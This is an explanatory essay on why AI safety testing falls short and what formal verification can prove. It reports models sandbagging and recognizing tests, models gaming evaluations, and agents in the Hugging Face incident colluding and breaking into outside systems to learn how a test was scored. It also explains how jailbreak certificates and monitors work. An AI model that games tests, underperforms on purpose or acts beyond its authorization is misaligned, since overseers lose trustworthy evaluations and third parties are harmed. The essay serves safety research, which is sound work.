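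In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) also point out that red-teaming exercises often end as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could act on it. They want developers to measure "harmful capability uplift", which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with ordinary tools. This takes three trials of the same task, one with people alone, one with the model alone, and one with people using the model. The uplift is the third result divided by the first, so if people complete two steps of a task without the model and six with it, the uplift is 3. If nobody could do the task without the model, the uplift is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues say this calls for the closest scrutiny.

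Readers need to see the results behind the ratio, because a rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 30% to 90% both give an uplift of 3. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they have to use a harmless substitute. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that results on the substitute predict results on similar tasks, with a minimum R² of, for example, 0.25, which would leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained. Such trials can also take months, and the developer may have released another model by then.

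Even testers who try hard may underestimate a model's abilities if it is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers in its 2026 risk report that a model might do this because someone told it to, or on its own to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. To sandbag only on tests, the model would have to be able to tell which tasks were tests.

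### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model can recognize a test by its implausible story, fictional companies or leftover files. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for files with names like "grader.py" and reason about what would score well. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

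Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it doesn't recognize a test and never when it does. If it recognizes none of 520 test prompts, it has about a 0.5% chance of passing them all. If it recognizes 90% of them, its harm rate across the whole test falls to 0.1%, and its chance of passing rises to about 59%. In ordinary use, where there is no test to recognize, it still misbehaves 1% of the time.

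Running ten times as many prompts would make up for the 90% figure, but testers don't know that figure. If the model recognized every test, it would pass a million prompts as easily as 520. The prompts it fails to recognize as tests may also differ from ordinary use in other ways.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a possible test. Hobbhahn reports rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. These are minimum figures, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo found low rates of deception in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could not rule out that the low rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

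*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which Apollo and OpenAI published in September 2025, found the same problem in a promising repair. Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. Covert action included lying to users, secretly breaking rules and underperforming on purpose. Across more than 180 test situations unlike those in the training, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

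However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert behavior became more common when the researchers removed this awareness and less common when they added it. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognizing the tests. For recognition to explain all of it, the trained o3 would have had to recognize about 97% of the situations in which it would otherwise have misbehaved. That rate is possible but remarkably high, so the training probably also had a real effect, though we can't tell from the study how large it was.

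In an outside review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, METR (2026) raised the same doubt about the company's tests. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. A later version of METR's review (2026) still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Reviewers can accept a conclusion about risk without trusting every test behind it, since the conclusion may also depend on what the model can do and how closely people monitor it.

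### How far realistic tests have helped

One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Kumari reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on records of real work inside the company and runs them on realistic computer systems. The company admits that it can't measure evaluation awareness perfectly, so models may recognize tests more often than its researchers detect. It therefore also relies on evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as the results of monitoring models in use.

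The UK AI Security Institute faced this difficulty when it tested three Anthropic models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that testing whether a model will misbehave is much harder than testing what it can do. When the models reasoned before answering, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But when the institute directly asked the models to tell tests of research sabotage from ordinary use, Opus 4.5 did slightly better than Sonnet 4.5.

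Hobbhahn warns that attempts to reduce evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, may only make it less visible. A model trained until it stopped mentioning tests could still recognize them. Similarly, when OpenAI penalized a model for writing down its plans to cheat, the model kept cheating without writing them down.

Researchers can look for signs that a model knows it is being tested in its internal activity, rather than relying on what it writes. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* by hugobowne reports that Anthropic did this with one of its 2026 models and found such signs in about 29% of test scenarios. Anthropic then suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognizing tests and monitoring. The model became more willing to help with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little, and it still misbehaved less than the unaltered Opus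 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This result is more reassuring than a low rate of awareness in the model's writing, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. It would be less reassuring if the model also represented tests in a way they had not found.

Anthropic has taken a simpler precaution in some case studies of AI agents, mainly choosing examples in which the model never wrote that it was being tested. The researchers acknowledge this is far from enough to settle the matter. They also warn that differences between models may partly reflect which set-ups the testers happened to find.

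*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving independent testers meaningful access and strengthening safeguards after release. These steps would make it easier to notice problems that the tests missed, but would not by themselves make the test scores more accurate.

### Aims that leave no trace in the answers

Making tests more realistic can't solve the whole problem, as an extreme example shows. *When can we trust model evaluations?* cites an idea from the researcher Paul Christiano about a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody has publicly factored. Testers can't give the model the factors because they don't know them. They could run every test they are able to write and never see the misbehavior, which might begin years later if someone published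 the factors.

No one has found a commercial chatbot with this trigger, but a more ordinary one, such as strong evidence that nobody is watching, could be nearly as hard for testers to reproduce. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides an aim during testing can leave the same record as a model without that aim. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and more prompts would not change it, because each one would only multiply it by 1.

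A model with a hidden aim might reveal it by mistake. A clean test result is therefore more reassuring the more often the developer would catch such a model. In July 2026, the AI safety researcher Alexa Pan asked how often that would be, in a question about Anthropic's April risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. The update assessed whether the model could keep secrets, reason without showing its reasoning, and act carefully and decisively.

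How much a clean test result should reassure anyone depends heavily on how often the checks would catch a dangerous model. An auditor might initially give a model a 10% chance of having a dangerous hidden aim, and the company's checks might never raise a false alarm. If the checks would catch such a model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.1%. If they would catch it 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8.2%. Readers can't distinguish these cases if the company reports the clean result without the catch rate.

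Developers can estimate how often testing catches a bad aim by training a model to have one and seeing whether a separate team finds it. The estimate may be too high, because a planted aim could be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company trained models to misbehave broadly and found their behavior obvious. It took this as evidence that similar misbehavior would be easy to notice, but said the Hugging Face incident had made it less confident.

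The central claim of Anthropic's risk report is that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight without detection. If this is true, the absence of observed plotting is good evidence that there is little of it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the report's other arguments fail if the claim is false. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that much of the evidence comes from tests, where a model with strong covert abilities might hide them. He also points out that the argument depends heavily on reading models' written reasoning, and that Anthropic disclosed exposing this reasoning to grading pressure during training.

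These uncertainties affected Anthropic's conclusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had raised its estimate of catastrophic harm since February. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's individual claims pointed to a "very low" risk from misalignment, but the company chose "low" to allow for being wrong. The adjustment is sensible, but it doesn't show what the catch rate is.

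### What auditors can check and what laws ask for

Seth and Sankarapu apply this argument to AI regulation. They compare the access to a model that the evidence accepted under a law assumes with the access that independent examiners normally get. When the first is greater, they call the difference an "audit gap". They sort the claims that regulators may want to check by the evidence each one needs:

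| Claim about a model | Evidence from its behavior | Evidence from inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Its bias or errors stay within stated limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
| It has a certain ability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| It has no hidden aim | Insufficient | Needed |
| It is not deceptive | Insufficient | Needed |

The second row covers only the presence of an ability, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability (the elicitation gap). Seth and Sankarapu accordingly include limits on catastrophic abilities among the claims that behavior alone can't establish.

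Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks. Singapore's AI Verify program did best, because it breaks broad principles into specific claims that outsiders can test. But its tests could not establish that a model had no hidden aims. California's SB-53 did worse, because independent examiners lack the access needed to check what companies say about catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" when outsiders can't repeat the check or the evidence doesn't support the claim, though a fragile claim may still be true.

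Their remedy is to give examiners three kinds of evidence from inside the model. For a claim that a model refuses to help make biological weapons, an examiner would look for the following:

- A probe that reads the model's internal numbers and predicts whether a prompt will lead to a refusal.
- An experiment that switches off the parts of the model thought to produce refusals and checks that it then refuses less often.
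- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to check that the pattern appeared during that training.

The examiner would repeat the developer's experiments inside secure hardware to keep the weights secret. An independent body would set minimum standards in advance, and the examiner would publish the outcome even if the experiments failed. Seth and Sankarapu want several kinds of evidence because a probe can predict a behavior from something that has no part in causing it.

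Some evidence suggests that looking inside a model could reveal what testing misses. In one study, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another exercise, teams tried to find an aim that other researchers had planted in a model. The teams with tools for looking inside the model did better than a team without access to its internals or training data.

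The 1% false-alarm rate would still matter if deception were rare. Among a million answers of which 100 were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 but would also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Examiners could use the probe to decide which answers to check, but a single alarm would not prove that a model was deceptive. A probe that flagged nothing would not prove that a model had no hidden aims either, because it might have learned to detect a different kind of deception.

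Seth and Sankarapu admit several limits. Examiners could run the simpler experiments on models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, but secure hardware can't yet handle the full set of experiments on models with 405 billion or more. A developer could also train a model to produce convincing internal evidence that had little to do with its behavior. And the proposed trial covers only claims that an examiner can check on a prepared set of examples, such as whether a model refuses certain requests. It leaves out the free-standing claim that a model has no hidden aims, even though claims of that kind are why examiners needed internal evidence.

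They also checked only four of their 21 frameworks against the original legal texts. They say they would reconsider their position if, over the next two or three years, testers routinely caught hidden aims before release without looking inside the models. If evidence from inside the models proves unreliable, they want regulators to ask companies for narrower claims.

### Harm from long tasks and many agents

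Even a model with no hidden aim can cause harm that short tests miss. Vaccaro and colleagues note that fixed tests can't capture harms that develop through sustained interaction between people and models. Agents are harder still to test because an early mistake can affect hundreds of later steps, each tool gives the agent another way to act, and when several agents contribute to a result, it can be hard to tell which one caused it.

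Behavior that is rare in a single agent is also more likely to occur somewhere in a large group. If each agent independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an unauthorized action, the chance that at least one agent in a group of 1,200 would do so is about 70% (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70). If the agents could communicate, others might then join in. Testing agents one at a time could measure the 1 in 1,000 rate correctly but reveal little about how far the action would spread.

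In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities when agents gained access to the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-ins mainly to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

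The agents do not seem to have been trying to hurt Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers that would help them pass the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. On either account, they were trying to do well on the test in ways their testers had not authorized, and a search for malicious intentions could easily have missed this.

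The behavior had first appeared in OpenAI's research systems more than two months before, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, could say little about those weeks because OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

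### When a test causes the harm

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards around its released products would have detected the agents' actions as unsafe. If so, the test was more dangerous than ordinary use of the same model would have been. But OpenAI was judging its own safeguards after the incident, and they might have detected the attack too late to stop it.

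Anthropic's tests have affected outsiders too. After OpenAI's incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorized access to real systems. The search missed another set of records, in which Anthropic found a fourth case in August. That case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz uses the delay to question the company's confidence that it would notice a model behaving badly. The objection is strong, because these models escaped notice for months without having to hide anything.

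Better isolation would reduce this danger, but it would not remove the conflict between safety and realism. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes first three cases in which a configuration mistake gave the models internet access, and then a test in which the UK AI Security Institute connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose. The model took unauthorized actions in that test too. A test on the real internet shows how a model behaves among real websites and people, but the people it affects have not agreed to take part. A simulated internet protects them but gives the model more chances to recognize that it is being tested.

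OpenAI plans to confine its agents more securely, monitor their reasoning and centralize its response to incidents. It also plans regular automated tests of its own research systems to find weaknesses in the confinement before its models do.

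## What has been proved about neural networks?

Dijkstra's proof about his division program covered infinitely many inputs. It is harder to prove anything about a neural network, the kind of program at the core of a chatbot, because its weights come from training. But a network only does arithmetic, and researchers have proved that some networks have useful properties.

To verify a network, researchers choose a set of inputs, state a property that the outputs should have, and prove that the output has this property for every input in the set. For example, the inputs might be all versions of a photograph of a stop sign in which every pixel's brightness is within 1% of the original. The property might be that the output is the label "stop sign".

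### Working out the range of each number

A network consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. One widely used function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, z). It leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one ReLU. It first calculates h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and then y = 2h − 1.2. Suppose a machine shuts down if y is positive, and its makers want to prove that this never happens when x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. They can work out the range of each number in turn:

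1. The smallest possible value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.
2. Both are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and h is also between 0.1 and 0.5.
3. Therefore 2h is between 0.2 and 1.0, and y is between −1.0 and −0.2.

So y is always negative, and the machine doesn't shut down for any of these inputs. This method, called interval arithmetic, is fast even for large networks, but the ranges it produces are often much too wide. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, then max(0, x) − max(0, x) is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they could vary separately between 0 and 1, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. In a network with many layers, such errors build up until the final range is useless.

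One remedy is to split the inputs into smaller ranges. If x is between 0 and 0.5, or between 0.5 and 1, the calculated range shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. With 100 pieces, it is only −0.01 to 0.01. But splitting each of the 3,072 numbers in a small color picture once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces. A better remedy is to keep track of which quantities depend on the same input, so that the two terms cancel. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a method of this kind that uses shapes called zonotopes. It is more precise than using intervals and still efficient.

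### An exact answer for an aircraft network

Some tools can determine exactly whether a network has a given property if they have enough time. If we know whether the input to each ReLU is positive or negative, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of positive and negative inputs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to avoid checking most of these combinations. Their program searches for an input that would break the property. It first lets some ReLUs have outputs that don't match their inputs, then corrects the mismatches one at a time. It considers a ReLU's positive and negative cases separately only when it has to. If it finds values that fit together, it has found a counterexample, and if it rules out every case, it has proved the property.

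The researchers tried this on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs. Earlier specialized tools had only worked on very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network would always report no conflict if the other aircraft was far enough away, and would never report no conflict if that aircraft was close and on a collision course. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

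These are real safety properties. Engineers could state them because the network's five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, so "close and on a collision course" can be written as a range of numbers.

### What today's tools can prove

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on the 3,373 problems in the main category. A tool could solve a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

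This tool combines bounds with splitting. Its upper and lower bounds for each unit are straight-line formulas rather than fixed numbers, and it adjusts the lines to make the bounds as tight as it can. If the bounds still don't settle the question, it splits the problem, for instance by treating the positive and negative cases of one ReLU separately, and calculates tighter bounds for each part.

The table shows the winner's results on some of the networks.

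| Network | Number of weights | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice obeys a stated rule across a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | A sentence and its paraphrases get the right label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels don't alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
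| Medium-sized image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to the picture don't alter the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers built as transformers (ViT) | 68,000 to 76,000 | A change of up to 1/255 in each brightness value doesn't alter the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The aircraft networks show how much the tools have improved. Some of the original problems took days or never finished, but three tools have now solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

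The results for transformers are less encouraging, and they matter most here because chatbots are transformers. The winner left 77 of 200 problems unsolved, even though these networks are more than 1,800 times smaller than VGGNet-16 and their designers had already simplified them. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because the designers had also removed the easiest problems. Still, transformers contain more kinds of curved function than ReLU networks, and curved functions are harder to enclose between straight lines.

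The sentence classifiers are the closest of these networks to a chatbot's safeguards. One is meant to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other is for medical questions. But each has only about 4,000 weights. A separate language model first turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only what the small classifier does with those numbers. In 61% of the problems, the winner found numbers within the permitted range that the classifier got wrong, although some of these may not correspond to any sentence.

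Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. In another part of the competition, one image classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 labeled 83.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, and a tool could prove the label stable for 66.0%. A classifier of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, labeled 57.2% correctly, and a tool could prove the label stable for 35.5%.

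Verification tools are programs themselves and can have bugs. The organizers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool NeuralSAT, 10 from ACT, and one from the winner. ACT reported all 200 transformer problems as proved, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose a faulty tool because it contains few, if any, known counterexamples. A tool that wrongly reports a proof still gets the points if nobody finds a counterexample. In the long term, the organizers want tools to write out proofs that a separate program can check.

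The second-place tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code. This gives some support to OpenAI's suggestion that AI systems might help people verify other AI systems, though only for networks of the size used in the competition.

### Guarantees from random noise

The tools described so far have to follow a calculation through every layer. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works on much larger networks. The developer makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common label. The guarantee applies only to that label, not to the network's answer for any single picture.

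Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the second most common one. An attacker can't change the result of the vote without changing the picture by at least the radius R:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If σ is 0.25, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then R = 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

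We can see why by picturing the worst case, a flat boundary between the two labels. If the noise carries only 1% of the copies across this boundary, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the original input, a distance of about 0.58 (2.33 × 0.25).

To measure the size of a change, we square the change in each brightness value, add up the squares and take the square root. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 0.58 could change one value by just under 0.58, or about 22,000 values by 1/255 each, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. A VGGNet-16 picture has 150,528 values, so the attacker could not change all of them by even one step.

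The certificate is probabilistic because the developer has to estimate p_A and p_B by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, by the same reasoning as in the rule of three. The certified radius is then about 0.62 for the same noise. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises only to about 0.95. With either number of copies, the chance that the certified radius is too large is at most 1 in 1,000.

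### Certificates for changed prompts

These methods don't transfer directly to chatbots, because an attacker can't change a word by a small numerical amount such as 0.25. Researchers have instead tried to prove that an attacker can't succeed by adding or changing a limited number of tokens.

Kumar and colleagues proposed one such method, erase-and-check, in 2023. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens of gibberish to the end of a harmful request. The method gives a filter the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One of them must be the original request, so if the filter always flags that request, no such ending can get the prompt through. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible endings, and the argument covers all of them, however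 large or complicated the filter is.

But the guarantee depends on the filter. If the filter misses the original request, the method may miss every version of it. The method also takes a lot of computation when the attacker can put the extra tokens anywhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens that might include three added ones, the filter has to check 166,751 versions. If the prompt is harmless, wrongly flagging any one of those versions would cause the method to reject it.

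Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, randomly leave out parts of the prompt many times and combine the model's results on the remaining fragments. In a simplified example, suppose each fragment contains 20 of a prompt's 100 tokens, and the model refuses 90% of the fragments. If an attacker changes two tokens, about 36% of fragments contain at least one of them. At least 54% of fragments still lead to refusals, so a majority is guaranteed. If the attacker changes three tokens, about 49% of fragments contain at least one, so refusals could fall to 41% and a majority is no longer guaranteed.

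A model usually does badly when most of the prompt is missing, so Cheng and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3 to handle incomplete prompts. In tests, their system reduced the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The proof is separate from these test results and covers only attacks that change no more than the certified number of tokens.

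A proof can also rest on an assumption that is false in practice. SmoothLLM, an earlier defense, randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from known attacks, which is more realistic, but a new kind of attack might not follow the same pattern.

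Conversations weaken these guarantees further. If a certificate guarantees at least a 95% chance of a safe answer on each turn, multiplying the chances guarantees only a 36% chance that all answers in a 20-turn conversation are safe (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee if the model has a property called safety persistence, which allows a higher figure for each turn. At 99% per turn, the guarantee for 20 turns would be about 82%. But someone has to show that the model has this property, and the guarantee applies only to attackers whose changes stay within a fixed limit.

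### Limits on the chance of a harmful answer

Other researchers try to put an upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer, which is closer to what the public wants to know. *Lumos* (2025) tests two small chatbots, Llama-3.2-3B (3 billion weights) and Qwen3-4B (4 billion). For each of ten requests, the researchers sampled 50 jailbreaks at random and calculated a certified range for the probability of a safe answer.

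For seven of the requests, the lower limit for Qwen3-4B was between 54% and 79%, so even the best of these certificates allows a harmful answer about one time in five. For the other three, the upper limit was 21%, so the model was usually unsafe. These results are useful for comparing models, but they come from sampling, like the limits from the rule of three after a clean test, and they apply only to jailbreaks drawn from the same source. They don't limit what an attacker could achieve by searching for the best jailbreak.

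*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also aims for formal limits on the probability of harmful output, and notes that existing verification methods don't readily apply to language models. *C-SafeGen* (2026) describes a system that uses a second model to check the answer as the chatbot writes it, and changes how the chatbot chooses its next words to keep the calculated risk below a limit. The limit holds with high probability for a particular set-up and under stated assumptions.

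### Proofs about parts of a language model

Whole language models are too large for the usual verification tools, so some researchers verify only a part. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) built filters for toxic language from three language models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion weights. They ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each filter and recorded the numbers that reached its last step, which decides whether to flag a prompt. They then drew boxes around those numbers and tried to prove that the last step would flag every point inside.

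The calculation is the interval arithmetic described above, and it is exact for a single step. Every box contained points that the filter would not flag. This rules out a guarantee for any whole box, but it doesn't show that anyone can get past the filter. The researchers couldn't turn the points back into text, and some may lie in parts of the box that no prompt reaches.

The boxes also described toxic language poorly. For the Llama filter, a single box included only 23% of the toxic prompts set aside for testing. Even if the researchers had proved that the filter flagged every point in the box, the proof would not have covered the other 77%.

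Researchers can also use proofs to check whether they have understood a model correctly. They often study a model through a second, simpler network, trained to imitate one layer with parts that people can label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which an auditor checks a request and sees labels about growing a pathogen. When the request is reworded slightly without changing its meaning, the labels are about workplace culture instead, and the auditor lets it through.

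Ladner and Althoff studied the version of GPT-2 with about 124 million weights. They calculated guaranteed limits on how far the stand-ins for its layers could differ from the real layers when someone replaced words with synonyms. The differences were much larger in later layers, and the researchers considered them too large for meaningful interpretation. Special training reduced the guaranteed limit for one layer by about 90%. But of the 20 most active labeled parts, they found only two or three that they could prove would stay among the most active. They treated each layer separately because verification tools can't yet handle the full model.

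Understanding how a model works can also shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues trained very small, single-layer transformers to find the largest number in a list. There are about 17 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, so a computer could try them all. There are more than 10³⁶ lists of 20 such numbers, which is too many to try. But if researchers have worked out that the model compares numbers and copies the largest, a proof may only need to check how it handles the 4,096 possible pairs of numbers.

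This approach gives a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that it also tests the explanation, because a better account of how the model works gives a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed minimum. The main obstacle was that no explanation accounts for every detail of the weights, so the proof has to assume that the unexplained details combine in the worst possible way, and their effects accumulate. Gross and colleagues had not yet tried the method on larger models or less artificial tasks. Even with a guaranteed accuracy of 99.9%, a model could fail on some inputs, and an attacker could look for them.

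### Why a stable answer can still be harmful

Many of the proofs above show that small changes to an input don't alter the output. This is usually what people want for pictures, because a stop sign is still a stop sign after each pixel changes slightly. Such a proof is much less useful for a chatbot, because if the chatbot answers a plain request for nerve gas with a working recipe, the proof would guarantee that it gives the recipe for similar requests too.

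The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. A request for a mustard recipe and one for a mustard gas recipe differ by a single word, but the chatbot should answer only the first. Translating the second request into Finnish changes almost every word, but the chatbot should still refuse it.

Such certificates also cover very few of the prompts that people could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about 10¹⁸ prompts differ from a given 20-token prompt in at most three places. Certificates for a billion prompts would therefore cover at most about 10²⁷ of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts.

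Researchers would also need a specification of harm to prove that every answer is harmless, and nobody has written one yet. The aircraft engineers could define danger by distance and direction, which their network received as inputs, but Kezins and colleagues point out that harm has no natural definition in terms of text.

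## What would a guarantee for a general AI system require?

A proof that a chatbot's answers are harmless would have to cover the people who read them and the rest of the world as well as the text. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what such a proof would need. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

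- A world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's environment and of how the system's actions change it.
- A specification, which states precisely which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Most proofs about neural networks only relate inputs to outputs, such as a picture to its label. With a world model, people can also state and check rules about outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt.

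### Why the framework doesn't rely on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues make the familiar objection that red-teaming can miss serious faults. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

They also worry that conditions may change after a test. A self-driving car might cover a million miles without needing help, but that result would no longer apply if other drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive around them. Powerful AI is likely to change its own surroundings in similar ways.

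Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for having a theory as well as tests, but a weaker one for proofs about AI, because engineers understand loads on steel much better than anyone understands how people will use a chatbot's answers. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend funding both cheap tests and ambitious proofs.

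### Levels of rigor

Developers can build each of the three parts more or less rigorously. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contains hidden assumptions about the world | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges follow their intuitions | Improvised tests |
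| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people check against known scientific models | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few manageable properties | Tests that fill in templates at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | Formal rules that rely on neural networks to recognize some human concepts | Automated red-teaming from outside |
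| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit part by part | Automated red-teaming that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for safety in general | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same search, starting where danger seems likeliest |
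| 8 | | | A search with a known limit on what it has not yet covered |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

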